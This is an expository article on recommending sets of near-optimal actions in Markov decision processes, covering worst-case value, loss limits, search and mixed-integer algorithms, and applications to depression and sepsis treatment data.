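# Sets of near-optimal actions in Markov decision processes estimated from data

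## Why recommend several actions, and why small losses add up

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. At each step, someone observes the state of a system, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the system then moves to a new state that depends partly on chance. The model originated in operations research in the 1950s. Ecologists, economists and health researchers now use it, and it underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards.

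Solving an MDP usually means finding one best action for each state. That is enough for a robot, which carries out whatever the solution prescribes. But a doctor makes the final decision, often knows things about the patient that no model includes, and may well ignore a system that leaves nothing to decide. Since about 2008, researchers have therefore been developing decision aids that return a set of acceptable actions in each state and leave the choice to a person. Repeated decisions make this harder, because an action that causes almost no loss when taken once can cause a large loss when a person picks it at every visit for ten years.

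### States, actions and values

Milani Fard and Pineau (2011), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, describe an MDP by five components. The first two are a set of states and, for each state, a set of available actions. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. Rewards assign a number to taking each action in each state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ, so at γ = 0.97 per year a benefit ten years away counts for about 0.74 of the same benefit today. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything in the past that bears on the future.

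Medical treatment fits this pattern fairly well. In diabetes care, as *Optimal treatment recommendations for diabetes patients using the Markov decision process* describes it, a doctor examines the patient and chooses a treatment based on what they find, and the patient's state then changes in a way that can't be predicted with certainty. An MDP improves on a fixed if-then rule because it accounts for the later consequences of a decision. *Automatic therapy planning based on concept drift* makes this comparison for exercise therapy.

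An invented patient visits a clinic once a year, and their blood sugar is either in control or out of control. A year in control is worth 0.90 and a year out of control 0.70, on a scale where 1 is a year in full health. A patient in control continues treatment and has a 90% chance of still being in control the next year. For a patient out of control, the doctor can prescribe tablets, which restore control by the next visit with probability 0.5, or injections, which do so with probability 0.6 but lower that year's value by 0.02 because injecting is a nuisance. The discount factor is 0.97, and for simplicity the process runs forever.

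A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, for instance "give injections whenever the patient is out of control". Its value in a state, V(s), is the expected discounted total of all rewards from that state on. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a now and following the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the two together:

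Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum is over all next states. The equation separates the first step from everything after it. An asterisk marks the optimal versions. Q∗(s, a) is the value of taking a in s and acting optimally afterward, and V∗(s), the optimal value, is the largest Q∗(s, a) among the available actions.

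Injections are optimal for the invented patient. The optimal value is 29.00 in control and 28.69 out of control, a difference of 0.31. Tablets give 0.02 more now, but they lower the chance of gaining that 0.31 by 0.1, which reduces the value by 0.03 after discounting. So Q∗ for tablets is lower than V∗ by about 0.01, or less than four days of healthy life. This difference, V∗(s) − Q∗(s, a), is the action's one-step loss, the amount the patient loses if the doctor takes the action once and acts optimally afterwards.

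### Two reasons for offering a choice

Few doctors would want a computer to forbid tablets over a difference of four days of healthy life. The patient may hate needles, and 0.02 is at best an average of how much people mind them. This is one of the two situations for which Milani Fard and Pineau propose sets of actions. Even if the model is entirely correct, the top few actions may differ by less than anyone cares about. A person can then choose among them by considering what the model leaves out, such as side effects, cost or the patient's history.

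Near-ties like these arise partly from how modellers choose rewards. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, point out that medical applications often use survival as the reward because it is easy to measure and everyone agrees it matters. But two doses of a drug may keep patients alive equally often while the larger one does serious harm in other ways. A reward that counts only survival gives the two doses nearly equal values, so a solver that returns one best action may pick the harmful dose because of a difference in the third decimal place.

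The person may also have information that the model lacks. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) assume that the human observes the full state, while the software receives a representation that may have lost information. Their examples of what the software may lack are a doctor's conversations with patients, a sports scout's impression of a player, and an officer's knowledge of which resources are available in a disaster. When information is lost, they note, the software's top-ranked action is likely to be suboptimal anyway.

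The other situation arises when the transition probabilities are estimated from data. A hospital's analysts have only a finite number of patients to estimate them from, so the estimated model may rank the actions wrongly. As an extreme example, suppose two treatments succeed in 50.1% and 50.0% of cases, and each is given to eleven patients. *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (Song and Marrero, 2026) reports that the worse treatment will have strictly more successes 41% of the time. In such a case, it seems more honest to show both treatments than to recommend only the one that did better in the data.

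### Two promises that a set can make

These two situations call for different guarantees. When the model is right and several actions are nearly equal, the natural guarantee is that every permitted action is good enough, so the person may choose for any reason, even a bad one. When the data are too thin, the natural guarantee is that the set contains the best action. Milani Fard and Pineau acknowledge that the user must then be able to identify the best action in the set. A doctor with relevant knowledge of the patient might manage this, but one who picks the familiar drug may not pick the best one, and the guarantee doesn't limit how much worse that drug could be.

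Neither guarantee implies the other. The set of all available actions contains the best one but may also contain dangerous ones. A set containing only the second-best action can be safe, even though it omits the best.

Song and Marrero found both mismatches in practice. They built treatment menus for 244 patients with a statistical procedure that keeps every blood-pressure treatment whose simulated result is not significantly worse than that of a leading candidate. Their loss limit was 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, where 1 is a year in full health. For 203 of the patients, some way of choosing from the menus lost more than the limit, even though the test treated the patient model as exactly known. The procedure dropped an optimal treatment for only 14 patients, so at least 189 had menus that kept every optimal treatment and still exceeded the limit. The opposite happened in a small test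 problem with two decisions, where the procedure worked from estimates of what would follow the first choice. It excluded an optimal action in 195 of 200 runs, but the loss stayed within the limit in all of them.

Milani Fard and Pineau pursue only the guarantee that every permitted choice is good enough, and leave model uncertainty to future work. Tang and colleagues do the same. This guarantee is more demanding in one respect, since it has to hold whatever the person chooses, but an analyst can check it by calculation, whereas checking whether a doctor can find the best action in a set takes an experiment with doctors.

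### Worst-case value and the loss limit

A set-valued policy assigns each state a non-empty set of permitted actions, which Song and Marrero call the menu. Milani Fard and Pineau call such a policy "non-deterministic". Tang and colleagues prefer "set-valued" because the rule itself is deterministic. It always gives the same menu in the same state, and only the person's choice from that menu is open. Any way of acting that always picks from the menus is a compliant policy. With two permitted actions in each of ten states, there are already 2¹⁰ = 1,024 compliant policies that fix one action per state.

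To promise something about all of them, it is enough to promise it about the worst. The worst-case value W(s) of a set-valued policy is the expected total reward from state s when the person makes the least favourable permitted choice now and at every later step. It obeys a Bellman equation with a minimum where the optimal value has a maximum:

W(s) = min over permitted a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′) ]

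Computing W is no harder than solving an ordinary MDP. Milani Fard and Pineau show that one can restrict the available actions to the menus, flip the sign of every reward and solve for the optimum, which is −W. Real users might choose at random, or choose differently on each visit to the same state depending on what happened before. Song and Marrero add that even then the expected total cannot fall below W.

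Planning for the worst case is reasonable mainly because some people have steady preferences. A clinic that always takes the cheapest permitted drug, or a patient who always refuses injections, will choose the same slightly inferior action at every visit, for good reasons. If the actions they prefer are also the permitted ones that score lowest in the model, they will follow the worst policy that the recommendations allow. A worst-case guarantee does rule out some harmless choices, since doctors do not deliberately pick the worst option.

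The loss limit is how far W may fall below V∗. Song and Marrero set it as an amount, so that V∗(s) − W(s) must not exceed it in any state. Milani Fard and Pineau set it as a proportion, requiring W(s) ≥ (1 − ε) V∗(s), mainly because this makes the derivations cleaner. Tang and colleagues, who write ζ for the proportion, make the same choice for a medical reason. A loss of 0.5 is 5% of what a healthy patient with a value of 10 can expect, but half of what a very sick patient with a value of 1 can expect. A proportional limit shrinks with the patient's prospects. It also requires optimal values that are never negative, which is awkward when the rewards include penalties. But people can read an amount directly, as days or months of healthy life.

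Adding actions to a menu never raises its worst-case value W, because the old worst choice is still available. Maximising W alone therefore gives no reason to offer more than one action. Tang and colleagues considered treating each possible menu as a single action and running a standard solver, but found that the solver selects menus containing only one action. Flexibility, usually measured as the number of permitted state-action pairs, has to be a separate objective, maximised subject to the loss limit.

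The discussion so far concerns the worst choice within one model. When the data don't settle which model is correct, there is also a worst model to consider from the uncertainty set, which contains the models that the data cannot rule out.

### Why a list of near-best actions goes wrong

An obvious way to choose which actions to permit is to solve the MDP in the ordinary way and, in each state, permit every action whose Q∗ value is within ε of the best. This takes little computation, treats each state separately, and always permits at least one action. A recent system by Straitouri and colleagues uses a version of this method. It rescales an AI agent's scores to run from 0 to 1, adds a small random boost to every score except the top one, and permits the actions that then score within ε of the top. They tune ε on the results that people achieve. This is a sensible way to get good average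 performance from the people in the trial, but it doesn't limit how much a different person could lose.

The shortcut does not keep losses within a limit, and Tang and colleagues attribute this to the definition of Q∗. Q∗(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. But the person will be offered another list at the next state and may again choose a near-best action. The loss calculated for each action therefore leaves out losses from later deviations.

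Tang and colleagues construct, for another purpose, an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.9. In the state next to the goal, a step forward earns a reward of 1. A step back earns nothing, but the person can then return and collect the reward two steps late, so its Q∗ is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and its one-step loss is 19%. The shortcut therefore permits the step back under a proportional limit of 20%. A person who takes it every time goes back and forth forever and earns nothing, so the actual loss is 100%.

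The general relation between one-step loss and total loss takes only a few lines. Write ℓ(s, a) = V∗(s) − Q∗(s, a) for the one-step loss, and ρ(s) = V∗(s) − W(s) for the total loss under the worst permitted choices. Subtracting the Bellman equation for W from V∗, and adding and subtracting the optimal future value, gives a recursion that Song and Marrero use:

ρ(s) = max over permitted a of [ ℓ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s′) ]

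The person pays the one-step loss now and inherits whatever loss awaits in the next state. Suppose that no permitted action has a one-step loss above ε, and let R be the largest total loss in any state. Then R can be no more than ε + γR, and rearranging gives

R ≤ ε / (1 − γ)

Tang and colleagues reach the same bound by writing out the series ε + γε + γ²ε + …, in which each term is the loss one step further into the future. The total loss can equal the bound if every state offers a permitted action that loses the full ε. The multiplier on ε, 1/(1 − γ), is about 33 at γ = 0.97 and 100 at γ = 0.99. It is smaller for a process that stops after a fixed number of steps. Ten annual decisions give about 8.8 at γ = 0.97 and 10 without discounting.

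Tang and colleagues describe a fix that follows from the bound. The total loss stays within a limit if every permitted action has a one-step loss of at most (1 − γ) times that limit. With a limit of 0.1 and γ = 0.97, the threshold drops to 0.003. This rule is safe, but it assumes that the person will lose the maximum at every future step, which is often impossible in the system.

The diabetes example shows that the repaired rule can be too strict. It forbids tablets because their one-step loss is 0.010, but the doctor chooses between tablets and injections only in years when the patient is out of control. Starting from such a year, a doctor who always gives tablets will face the choice about seven times, after discounting, for a total loss of about 0.07. Starting from a year in control, the total is 0.05. Both are within the limit of 0.1, so a menu of tablets and injections is acceptable.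 Judging a menu correctly requires working out where the permitted actions lead, because the shortcut takes too little of the future into account and the repaired rule is based on the worst case.

### Ten decisions

The difficulty appears even in a small example with no randomness. A person makes ten decisions in a row, and rewards are not discounted. Each time, action A gives a reward of 1.00 and action B gives 0.95, and neither affects what comes later. The states are the ten positions in the sequence. The best possible total is 10.00, and the loss limit is 0.1.

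The one-step loss of B is 0.05 in every state. That is half the limit, so the shortcut permits B everywhere. But a person who always chooses B collects 9.50 and loses 0.5, five times the limit. The repaired rule divides the limit by ten, which gives a threshold of 0.01 and forbids B everywhere. The correct answer is to permit B in two of the ten states, because two choices of B lose 0.10, which is just within the limit, and a third would bring the loss to 0.15.

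| Rule | States that keep B | Permitted state-action pairs | Worst total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step loss at most 0.1 | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |
| One-step loss at most 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 0.00 |
| Most pairs with total loss at most 0.1 | 2 | 12 | 0.10 |

There are 45 ways to choose the two states out of ten in which to permit B. All 45 answers have the same size and the same worst-case loss, and nothing in the model favours one over another. They cannot be combined, because the union of any two different answers permits B in at least three states. Whether B is acceptable in one state therefore depends on what the menus permit in the other nine. Milani Fard and Pineau give an example with the same property and warn algorithm designers that adding an option in one state can rule out options in others, so changing menus one state at a time may lead to a poor result.

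The result also changes if the limit is 1% of the optimal value instead of a flat 0.1. The two limits are equal at the first decision, where the optimal value is 10.00. But the limit has to hold in every state, and with four decisions left the optimal value is only 4.00. The allowed loss is then 0.04, which rules out even one B. Only five answers with two B's meet this limit, and all of them permit B at the first decision and at one of the next five.

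In this example, the person could be allowed to choose B whenever they most want it, instead of only in two fixed states, until the allowance runs out. This would stay within the limit, but the state would have to record how many times they had already chosen B. In a realistic model, recording past losses could multiply the number of states many times over. The methods for sets of actions mostly accept the restriction to fixed states and look for good menus using the existing states.

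That leaves choosing among equally large answers, whose number grows quickly. Song and Marrero prove a general version in which a process moves at random to one of n states, each with a good action and a slightly worse one, and the limit allows the worse action in up to k of them. There are then "n choose k" safe set-valued policies that cannot be enlarged without becoming unsafe. This gives the example's 45 for n = 10 and k = 2, and 184,756 for n = 20 and k = 10.

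## A known model: depression treatment

The ten-decision example can be solved by hand, but a medical model may have hundreds of state-action pairs. Milani Fard and Pineau's 2008 paper, *MDPs with Non-Deterministic Policies*, presents two algorithms for finding the largest set-valued policy within a loss limit and applies one to data from a clinical trial of depression treatments. Their 2011 paper repeats this work with proofs and adds an experiment in which people used set-valued policies to navigate Wikipedia. Both papers treat the estimated model as exact, so the only unknown is what the doctor will choose.

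### Checking a set of menus

Both algorithms must test whether given menus are acceptable. They compute the worst-case value W by solving the negated MDP, which keeps only the permitted actions and reverses the sign of every reward.

Suppose the menu in the earlier diabetes example offers both tablets and injections whenever the patient's blood sugar is out of control. In the negated model, the solver picks tablets every time and returns −28.62 for that state. The worst-case value is therefore 28.62, which is 0.24% below the optimal value of 28.69.

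The menus are acceptable if they meet the proportional limit, W(s) ≥ (1 − ε) V∗(s), in every state. Milani Fard and Pineau call this condition monotonic. Adding actions never raises W, so acceptable menus stay acceptable when actions are removed, as long as every state keeps at least one. For the same reason, an algorithm that finds unacceptable menus can rule out all menus formed by adding actions to them.

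### Judging each action separately

The quickest safe method allows for the largest permitted loss in the future. An action a passes in state s if

r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) (1 − ε) V∗(s′) ≥ (1 − ε) V∗(s)

The left side is the total from taking the action now if later choices lose the full proportion ε. An action that passes the test keeps the total within the limit even then, so menus containing only such actions are safe. The test uses V∗ and ignores the other menus, so whether an action passes does not depend on what else the menus permit. Exactly one largest set passes, and Milani Fard and Pineau call it the conservative policy.

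Rearranging the inequality shows how strict the test is. In terms of the one-step loss ℓ(s, a), it becomes

ℓ(s, a) ≤ ε / (1 − ε) × r(s, a)

The conservative policy includes an action only if its one-step loss is at most a small fraction of its immediate reward, however large the later rewards are. At ε = 1%, the fraction is 1/99. Tablets have an immediate reward of 0.70 and a one-step loss of 0.010, so the policy includes them only if ε is at least 1.4%, although a doctor who always prescribes them loses just 0.24%. The policy includes an action with no immediate reward only if that action is optimal, and it excludes even the optimal action if its immediate reward is negative.

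The conservative policy is just as strict in the ten-decision example. With a limit of 1%, it never permits B, because B's one-step loss of 0.05 is more than 1/99 of its reward of 0.95.

The shortcut of permitting every action whose Q∗ is within 1% of V∗ is too permissive. It permits B at the first six decisions, because at least five decisions then remain and 0.05 is no more than 1% of the remaining total. A person who picks B at all six loses 0.30 out of 10.00, whereas the largest safe set permits B at only two decisions.

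| Rule, with a limit of 1% | States that keep B | Worst loss from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Q∗ within 1% of V∗ | 6 | 3% |
| Conservative policy | 0 | 0% |
| Largest safe set | 2 | 1% |

### Sets that cannot grow

Safe policies can allow more actions than the conservative one. Milani Fard and Pineau call a safe policy non-augmentable if adding any single action would make it unsafe. They show that one model can have several such policies, using a chain of five states and a limit of 5%. In each of the first two states, action a has a reward of 0 and action b has a reward of −3. In the third state, the rewards are 100 for a and 99 for b. There are no further rewards, and discounting is negligible. The best total is 100, so the worst-case total must be at least 95.

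The conservative policy permits b in the third state, where the reward is immediate, but not in the first two. Its worst-case total is 99. Also permitting b in one of the first two states lowers the total to 96, which is still acceptable, but permitting it in both lowers the total to 93, which is not. The model therefore has two non-augmentable policies, and an algorithm that adds actions one by one ends at whichever it reaches first.

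Milani Fard and Pineau state that every non-augmentable policy includes the conservative one, because adding the conservative actions to a safe policy always keeps it safe. This is true in their example but not in general. Suppose b lowers the total by 2 instead of 3 in each of the first two states, and earns 96 instead of 99 in the third. The conservative policy still permits b in the third state, because 96 is above 95. Its worst-case total is now 96, and permitting b in either earlier state would lower it to 94. But a policy that permits only a in the third state can permit both actions in each earlier state, and its worst-case total is also 96. This policy permits one more action than the conservative policy and is non-augmentable, but does not include the conservative policy.

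The mistake has a practical consequence, because their search algorithm starts from the conservative policy and only ever adds to it.

### The mixed-integer program

Their other algorithm has no starting point and so avoids the problem. It is a mixed-integer program, in which a solver maximises a linear formula subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Each state-action pair has a variable x(s, a), which is 1 if the menu permits the action and 0 if it does not. Each state also has an ordinary variable V(s), which stands for the worst-case value. After solving the MDP in the usual way to obtain V∗, Milani Fard and Pineau impose these constraints:

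V(s) ≥ (1 − ε) V∗(s), for every state

Σ x(s, a) ≥ 1, summed over the actions in each state

V(s) ≤ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + Vmax (1 − x(s, a)), for every state-action pair

The constraint with ε is the loss limit. The one that sums x(s, a) prevents empty menus.

The constraint with Vmax keeps V(s) from exceeding the value of the worst permitted action. For each action the menu permits, x(s, a) is 1 and the last term is zero, so V(s) cannot exceed the value of taking that action. If the menu excludes an action, the last term adds Vmax, an upper bound on the total reward that any policy could earn. When rewards are never negative, this makes the right side large enough that the constraint always holds, so the excluded action does not limit V(s).

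Subject to these constraints, the solver maximises

Σ μ(s) V(s) + (Vmax − Vmin) Σ x(s, a)

Here Vmin is a lower bound on the total, and the weights μ(s), which can be the probabilities of starting in each state, sum to 1. The weighted average of the values can never change by more than Vmax − Vmin, which is the credit for one additional action. An improvement in the values therefore never outweighs the loss of an action, and the solver uses the values only to choose between sets of equal size.

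In the ten-decision example, five safe sets permit B twice. If μ weights all ten states equally, the program selects the set that permits B at the first two decisions, because fewer states then have a B still to come. The choice of μ can therefore affect which options a person sees.

A general-purpose solver does not use the fact that the loss limit is monotonic, so in the worst case it may have to consider every combination of permitted and excluded actions. Each additional state-action pair doubles the number of combinations.

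### Searching by adding actions

The search algorithm uses monotonicity. It puts all state-action pairs in a fixed order, starts from the conservative policy and tries adding the missing pairs one at a time. After each addition it computes W from the negated MDP. If the enlarged set violates the limit, the search drops it and skips every set that contains it. If the enlarged set is safe, the search repeats the procedure from there, trying only pairs that come later in the order so that it never evaluates the same set twice. When no more pairs can be added, it goes back a step and tries the next pair. It finally returns the largest safe set it has found.

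In the ten-decision example, the search begins with A alone in every state. It adds B at the first decision, then at the second, and then finds that adding B at any of the remaining eight would break the limit. It goes back and moves the second B to the third decision, and so on. The search has to check only 79 of the 1,024 ways to choose which decisions permit B.

At worst, the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs raised to the power d, where d is the number of actions the largest safe policy adds to the conservative one. A looser limit usually increases d, so the running time depends heavily on ε.

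Every set that the search returns meets the loss limit, because the search checks each addition. But it can miss the largest set if it starts from the conservative policy, as it does in the altered chain. Milani Fard and Pineau mention that the search can start from other policies. In the altered chain, starting with only a in every state leads to the larger set.

### A shortcut when no state can recur

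A patient in a four-step treatment plan cannot return to an earlier step. When no state can recur, the search needs to check only the missing action with the highest worst-case value in each state. If adding that action would violate the limit, the search can skip that state's other missing actions.

Milani Fard and Pineau prove that this does as well as the full search. They arrange the states in levels, so that each state leads only to later levels. Changing a menu can then alter worst-case values only at earlier levels. The search fills in the menus from the last level backward. When it reaches a state, all later menus are final, so the value of each action there is fixed.

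Suppose a menu includes an action worth 0.50 but excludes one worth 0.55. Adding the better action leaves the menu's minimum at 0.50, so no worst-case value changes in any state. A set that cannot grow must therefore already include the better action, so the search can build every such set by always adding the next-best action.

With 16 states and 19 actions, this reduces the candidates for each addition from as many as 304 to at most 16. The argument fails in a model with cycles, where adding an action can lower the value of a state that the patient later revisits and so change the ranking of the actions not yet added. In that case the shortcut still returns a safe set, but it may be smaller than the one the full search would find.

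The proof also shows a weakness in measuring flexibility by the number of actions. A menu's worst-case value depends on its worst action, so once the menu includes a poor action, adding better ones does not lower that value further. Maximising the number of actions therefore favours states where one additional loss allows many actions, and may leave other states with only one.

Milani Fard and Pineau suggest maximising the sum of the logarithms of the menu sizes instead. Menus of four actions and one action have the same total count as menus of three and two, but the sum of logarithms is larger for three and two, because 3 × 2 is more than 4 × 1. They kept the plain count because it is easier to optimise.

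### How hard the problem is

Both algorithms can take time exponential in the number of state-action pairs. In 2011 Milani Fard and Pineau suspected that the problem is NP-complete. If so, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but a fast method for always finding the largest set would also solve many other problems for which no fast method is known. They could show that checking is quick, since it only requires solving the negated MDP, but they had no proof that finding the answer is hard.

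Dräger, Forejt and colleagues later proved that choosing which actions to permit is NP-hard when some actions count for more than others. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015), they assign a penalty to each excluded action and look for the permitted sets with the smallest total penalty that still guarantee a required reward. They prove hardness by translating the knapsack problem into this one. The knapsack problem is to choose items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit.

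Song and Marrero apply the same idea to a single known model with a limit on the loss. As in their count of safe sets, a process moves at random to one of n states, each with a good action and a bad one. Here each state stands for an item, and taking the bad action reduces the return by the item's cost. Permitting the bad action adds the item's profit to the objective. The worst-case loss from the start is proportional to the total cost of the permitted bad actions, so the loss limit corresponds to the knapsack's capacity. A fast method that always found the best menus would therefore also solve any knapsack problem quickly.

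If every action counts equally, this particular construction is easy to solve by permitting the bad actions in order of their loss in value, smallest first, until no further loss is allowed. The proof therefore does not show how hard it is to maximise the unweighted number of permitted actions, which is what the 2008 and 2011 algorithms do. Song and Marrero list that as a question for future research in their November 2026 paper.

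Hardness results describe the most difficult cases, and many practical models are easier. Dräger and colleagues solved mixed-integer programs for known models with up to about 100,000 states, and Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025) report results for hundreds of thousands of states in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*. Their programs require a fixed level of performance from one starting state, whereas Milani Fard and Pineau require a proportion of the optimum in every state, so the model sizes are not directly comparable.

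### Timings on random models

Milani Fard and Pineau compared their two algorithms on random MDPs with five states. Each action always leads to the same next state, which was chosen at random. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, except for one action that earns 10, and the discount factor is 0.95. A process that continues forever among five states must revisit some of them, so the shortcut for models without cycles gives no guarantee here.

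Milani Fard and Pineau show the menus that the mixed-integer program found for one such model with 20 state-action pairs. The menus included five pairs at ε = 0, which is the minimum, one for each of the five states. They included six pairs at 1%, seven at 2% and eight at 3%.

The running times are averages over 20 models of each size, with 20 to 40 state-action pairs and ε = 1%. They ranged from hundredths of a second to around a hundred seconds and grew exponentially for both algorithms. The search had a higher fixed overhead, which the authors think may come from their simple implementation, but its running time grew more slowly with model size.

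In another test, with seven states and five actions, loosening the limit slowed the search but hardly affected the mixed-integer program. With a tight limit, few additions are safe, so the search ends early. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on the limit as well as the size of the model.

### Menus for patients with depression

The clinical trial enrolled more than 4,000 patients with depression and offered them up to four treatments in sequence. Milani Fard and Pineau describe a patient's state by the current treatment step and a score on the Quick Inventory of Depressive Symptomatology (QIDS). They divide the scores, which run from 5 (mildest) to 27 (most severe), into four groups. Four groups at four steps make 16 states, and with 19 treatments there are 304 state-action pairs.

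The reward is 1 if the patient reaches remission at any step and 0 otherwise, so the aim is to maximise the chance of remission. If the best plan gives a patient a 60% chance, a limit of ε = 0.02 guarantees at least 58.8% whichever permitted treatments the doctor chooses. The transition probabilities and rewards come from counting outcomes in the trial data.

The mixed-integer program could not handle a model of this size, but the search could, even without the shortcut. The table gives the menus at the second treatment step. Each column lists the treatments added to those already permitted at smaller values of ε.

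| QIDS score | ε = 0 | Added at ε = 0.01 | Added at ε = 0.015 | Added at ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9 | Cognitive therapy | None | Sertraline | Bupropion; citalopram with buspirone |
| 9 to 11 | Citalopram with bupropion | None | Citalopram with cognitive therapy | None |
| 12 to 15 | Venlafaxine | None | Citalopram with buspirone | Cognitive therapy |
| 16 to 27 | Cognitive therapy | Citalopram with cognitive therapy | None | None |
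| Treatments permitted, all groups | 4 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Running time for the whole model | 1.4 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 12.3 seconds | 118.7 seconds |

At ε = 0.01, only patients with the most severe symptoms have a choice. At 0.015, every group has two options, and at 0.02, patients with the mildest symptoms have four. The running time rises almost tenfold between 0.015 and 0.02, as expected when the search depth depends on ε. Two minutes is still short for a calculation that a hospital would run once and use for many patients. The sets of options may not be the largest possible if the search began from the conservative policy, as recommended.

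The paper suggests that a doctor could keep the whole table at hand, using a small ε when relying mainly on the system and a larger one when relying more on their own judgment. At this treatment step, each menu includes every action on the menu for the next smaller ε. If the same is true at the other steps, a doctor can move between columns during a patient's treatment and still lose no more than 2%, since removing actions from safe menus keeps them safe. The method doesn't guarantee this, because several sets can be equally large and a looser limit may favour a different combination of treatments.

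### How far to trust the 2% limit

The 2% limit applies to the estimated model, which is based on little data for each pair. Even if all 4,000 patients had gone through all four steps, and the treatments had been spread evenly over the 304 pairs, each pair would have had about 53 observations. When 30% of 53 patients recover, the standard error of that percentage is about 6 percentage points.

The actual number of observations varies from pair to pair. The available treatments change between steps, which concentrates patients on fewer options, but patients who recover early provide no data on later steps. Even with several times as many observations per pair, the error would be larger than the 1.2-point difference between 60% and 58.8%.

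The recommendations at ε = 0 look consistent with this amount of noise. The best treatment at the second step is cognitive therapy for the mildest symptoms, then two different drug treatments as symptoms become more severe, and cognitive therapy again for the most severe. This pattern may have a medical reason, but differences of a few patients could also produce it. Neither paper gives the number of patients behind each menu or confidence intervals for the values.

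Milani Fard and Pineau ran one test of how stable the menus are. They added random noise to the rewards and counted the state-action pairs that entered or left the menus at ε = 0.02. They conclude that the menus do not change drastically, since no more than about 16% of all pairs entered or left even when the noise was about as large as the rewards.

But most pairs are on no menu, so 16% of all pairs can be a large share of the menus. In the random model with 20 pairs, 16% would be about three pairs, and the menus at ε = 0.02 contain only seven. The test also left the transition probabilities unchanged, and it did not measure how much a person would lose by following the altered menus.

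Both papers also define an objective meant for uncertain estimates. For each pair of a permitted and an excluded action in the same state, it uses the probability, given the data, that the excluded action is better. The best menus minimize the largest of these probabilities. Milani Fard and Pineau offer no algorithm for this objective and leave model uncertainty to future work. The objective also does not limit the loss, since an excluded treatment that is very unlikely to be better than the permitted ones could still be much better if it is. Tang and colleagues later learned menus directly from patient records without estimating transition probabilities, but limited data also causes errors in values learned that way.

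## Learning the sets from recorded experience: sepsis treatment

The two algorithms in the depression study need a complete model, including the probability of every next state. Tang and colleagues' 2020 method learns menus without such a model, from a record of single transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It judges each action with one comparison, so it doesn't have to search through combinations of menus. The researchers applied it to the records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ dysfunction.

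### Learning from one transition at a time

The method is a form of temporal-difference learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value and corrects it after every transition. Suppose the current estimate for tablets in the diabetes example is 28.00. A patient takes tablets, has a year worth 0.70 and is in control at the next visit, where the estimated value is 29.00. Based on this patient alone, the value of tablets would be 0.70 + 0.97 × 29.00 = 28.83. With a step size of 0.1, the algorithm moves the old estimate a tenth of the way toward this target, to 28.08. A patient who stays out of control gives a lower target. Over many patients, the two outcomes influence the estimate in proportion to how often they occur, so the method does not require their probabilities as input.

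The best-known version, Q-learning, values the next state by its best action, and its estimates approach Q∗. To learn worst-case values instead, the algorithm must value the next state by its worst permitted action, which requires a rule for deciding which actions are permitted.

### The near-greedy rule

Write W(s, a) for the expected total from taking action a now and then meeting the worst permitted choice at every later step. Tang and colleagues permit an action if

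W(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) V∗(s)

This rule, called near-greedy, counts only the loss that the later menus make possible, whereas the conservative policy counts the full proportion ζ as lost in later choices. In the diabetes example, a doctor who always prescribes tablets loses 0.24%. The near-greedy rule therefore permits tablets at a limit of 0.25%, while the conservative policy permits them only when the limit reaches 1.4%.

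The definition is circular because the menus and the worst-case values determine each other. If states never recur, one can still compute both by starting at the last decision and working backward. The table shows this calculation for the ten-decision example, where A earns 1.00, B earns 0.95, and the limit is 1%.

| Decisions left | Threshold | Worst-case total after choosing B | B permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
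| 4 | 3.96 | 3.95 | No |
| 5 | 4.95 | 4.95 | Yes |
| 6 | 5.94 | 5.90 | No |
| 9 | 8.91 | 8.90 | No |
| 10 | 9.90 | 9.90 | Yes |

Choosing B once reduces the remaining total by exactly 1% when five decisions are left, and by more than 1% when fewer are left. With six to nine left, choosing B now and again at the fifth-last decision would exceed the 1% limit, but with ten left the two choices together stay within it. The rule therefore permits B twice, as many times as the full search does.

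The rule does not always permit as many actions as it could. It works backward and uses the allowance at the latest state where an extra action fits, even if the same allowance would permit more actions in earlier states. In the altered five-state chain from the depression section, it permits the action in the third state, which leaves no room for the two earlier actions that use less of the allowance.

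### The algorithm

The learning algorithm takes the loss limit ζ and the optimal values V∗ as inputs. It sets every estimate of W(s, a) to zero and then repeats these steps:

1. In the current state s, take an action a, chosen so that every action gets tried from time to time.
2. Observe the reward r and the next state s′.
3. Build a temporary menu for s′ from all actions whose current estimates are at least (1 − ζ) V∗(s′).
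4. If the menu contains any action, set the target to r plus γ times the lowest estimate on the menu.
5. If the menu is empty, set the target to r plus γ times the highest estimate among all actions in s′.
6. Move the estimate for s and a part of the way toward the target, and continue from s′.

Suppose the optimal value of the next state is 80 and ζ is 5%, which makes the threshold 76. If the estimates for the three actions in that state are 79, 77 and 60, the temporary menu contains the first two actions and the target uses the lower of their estimates, 77. Early in training, the estimates might be 50, 40 and 30. No action reaches the threshold, so the target uses the highest estimate, 50.

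All estimates start at zero, so at first every menu with a positive threshold is empty. The fallback in step 5 makes the algorithm behave like ordinary Q-learning until some actions reach their thresholds. Finally, the algorithm applies the near-greedy rule to its estimates and returns the resulting menus.

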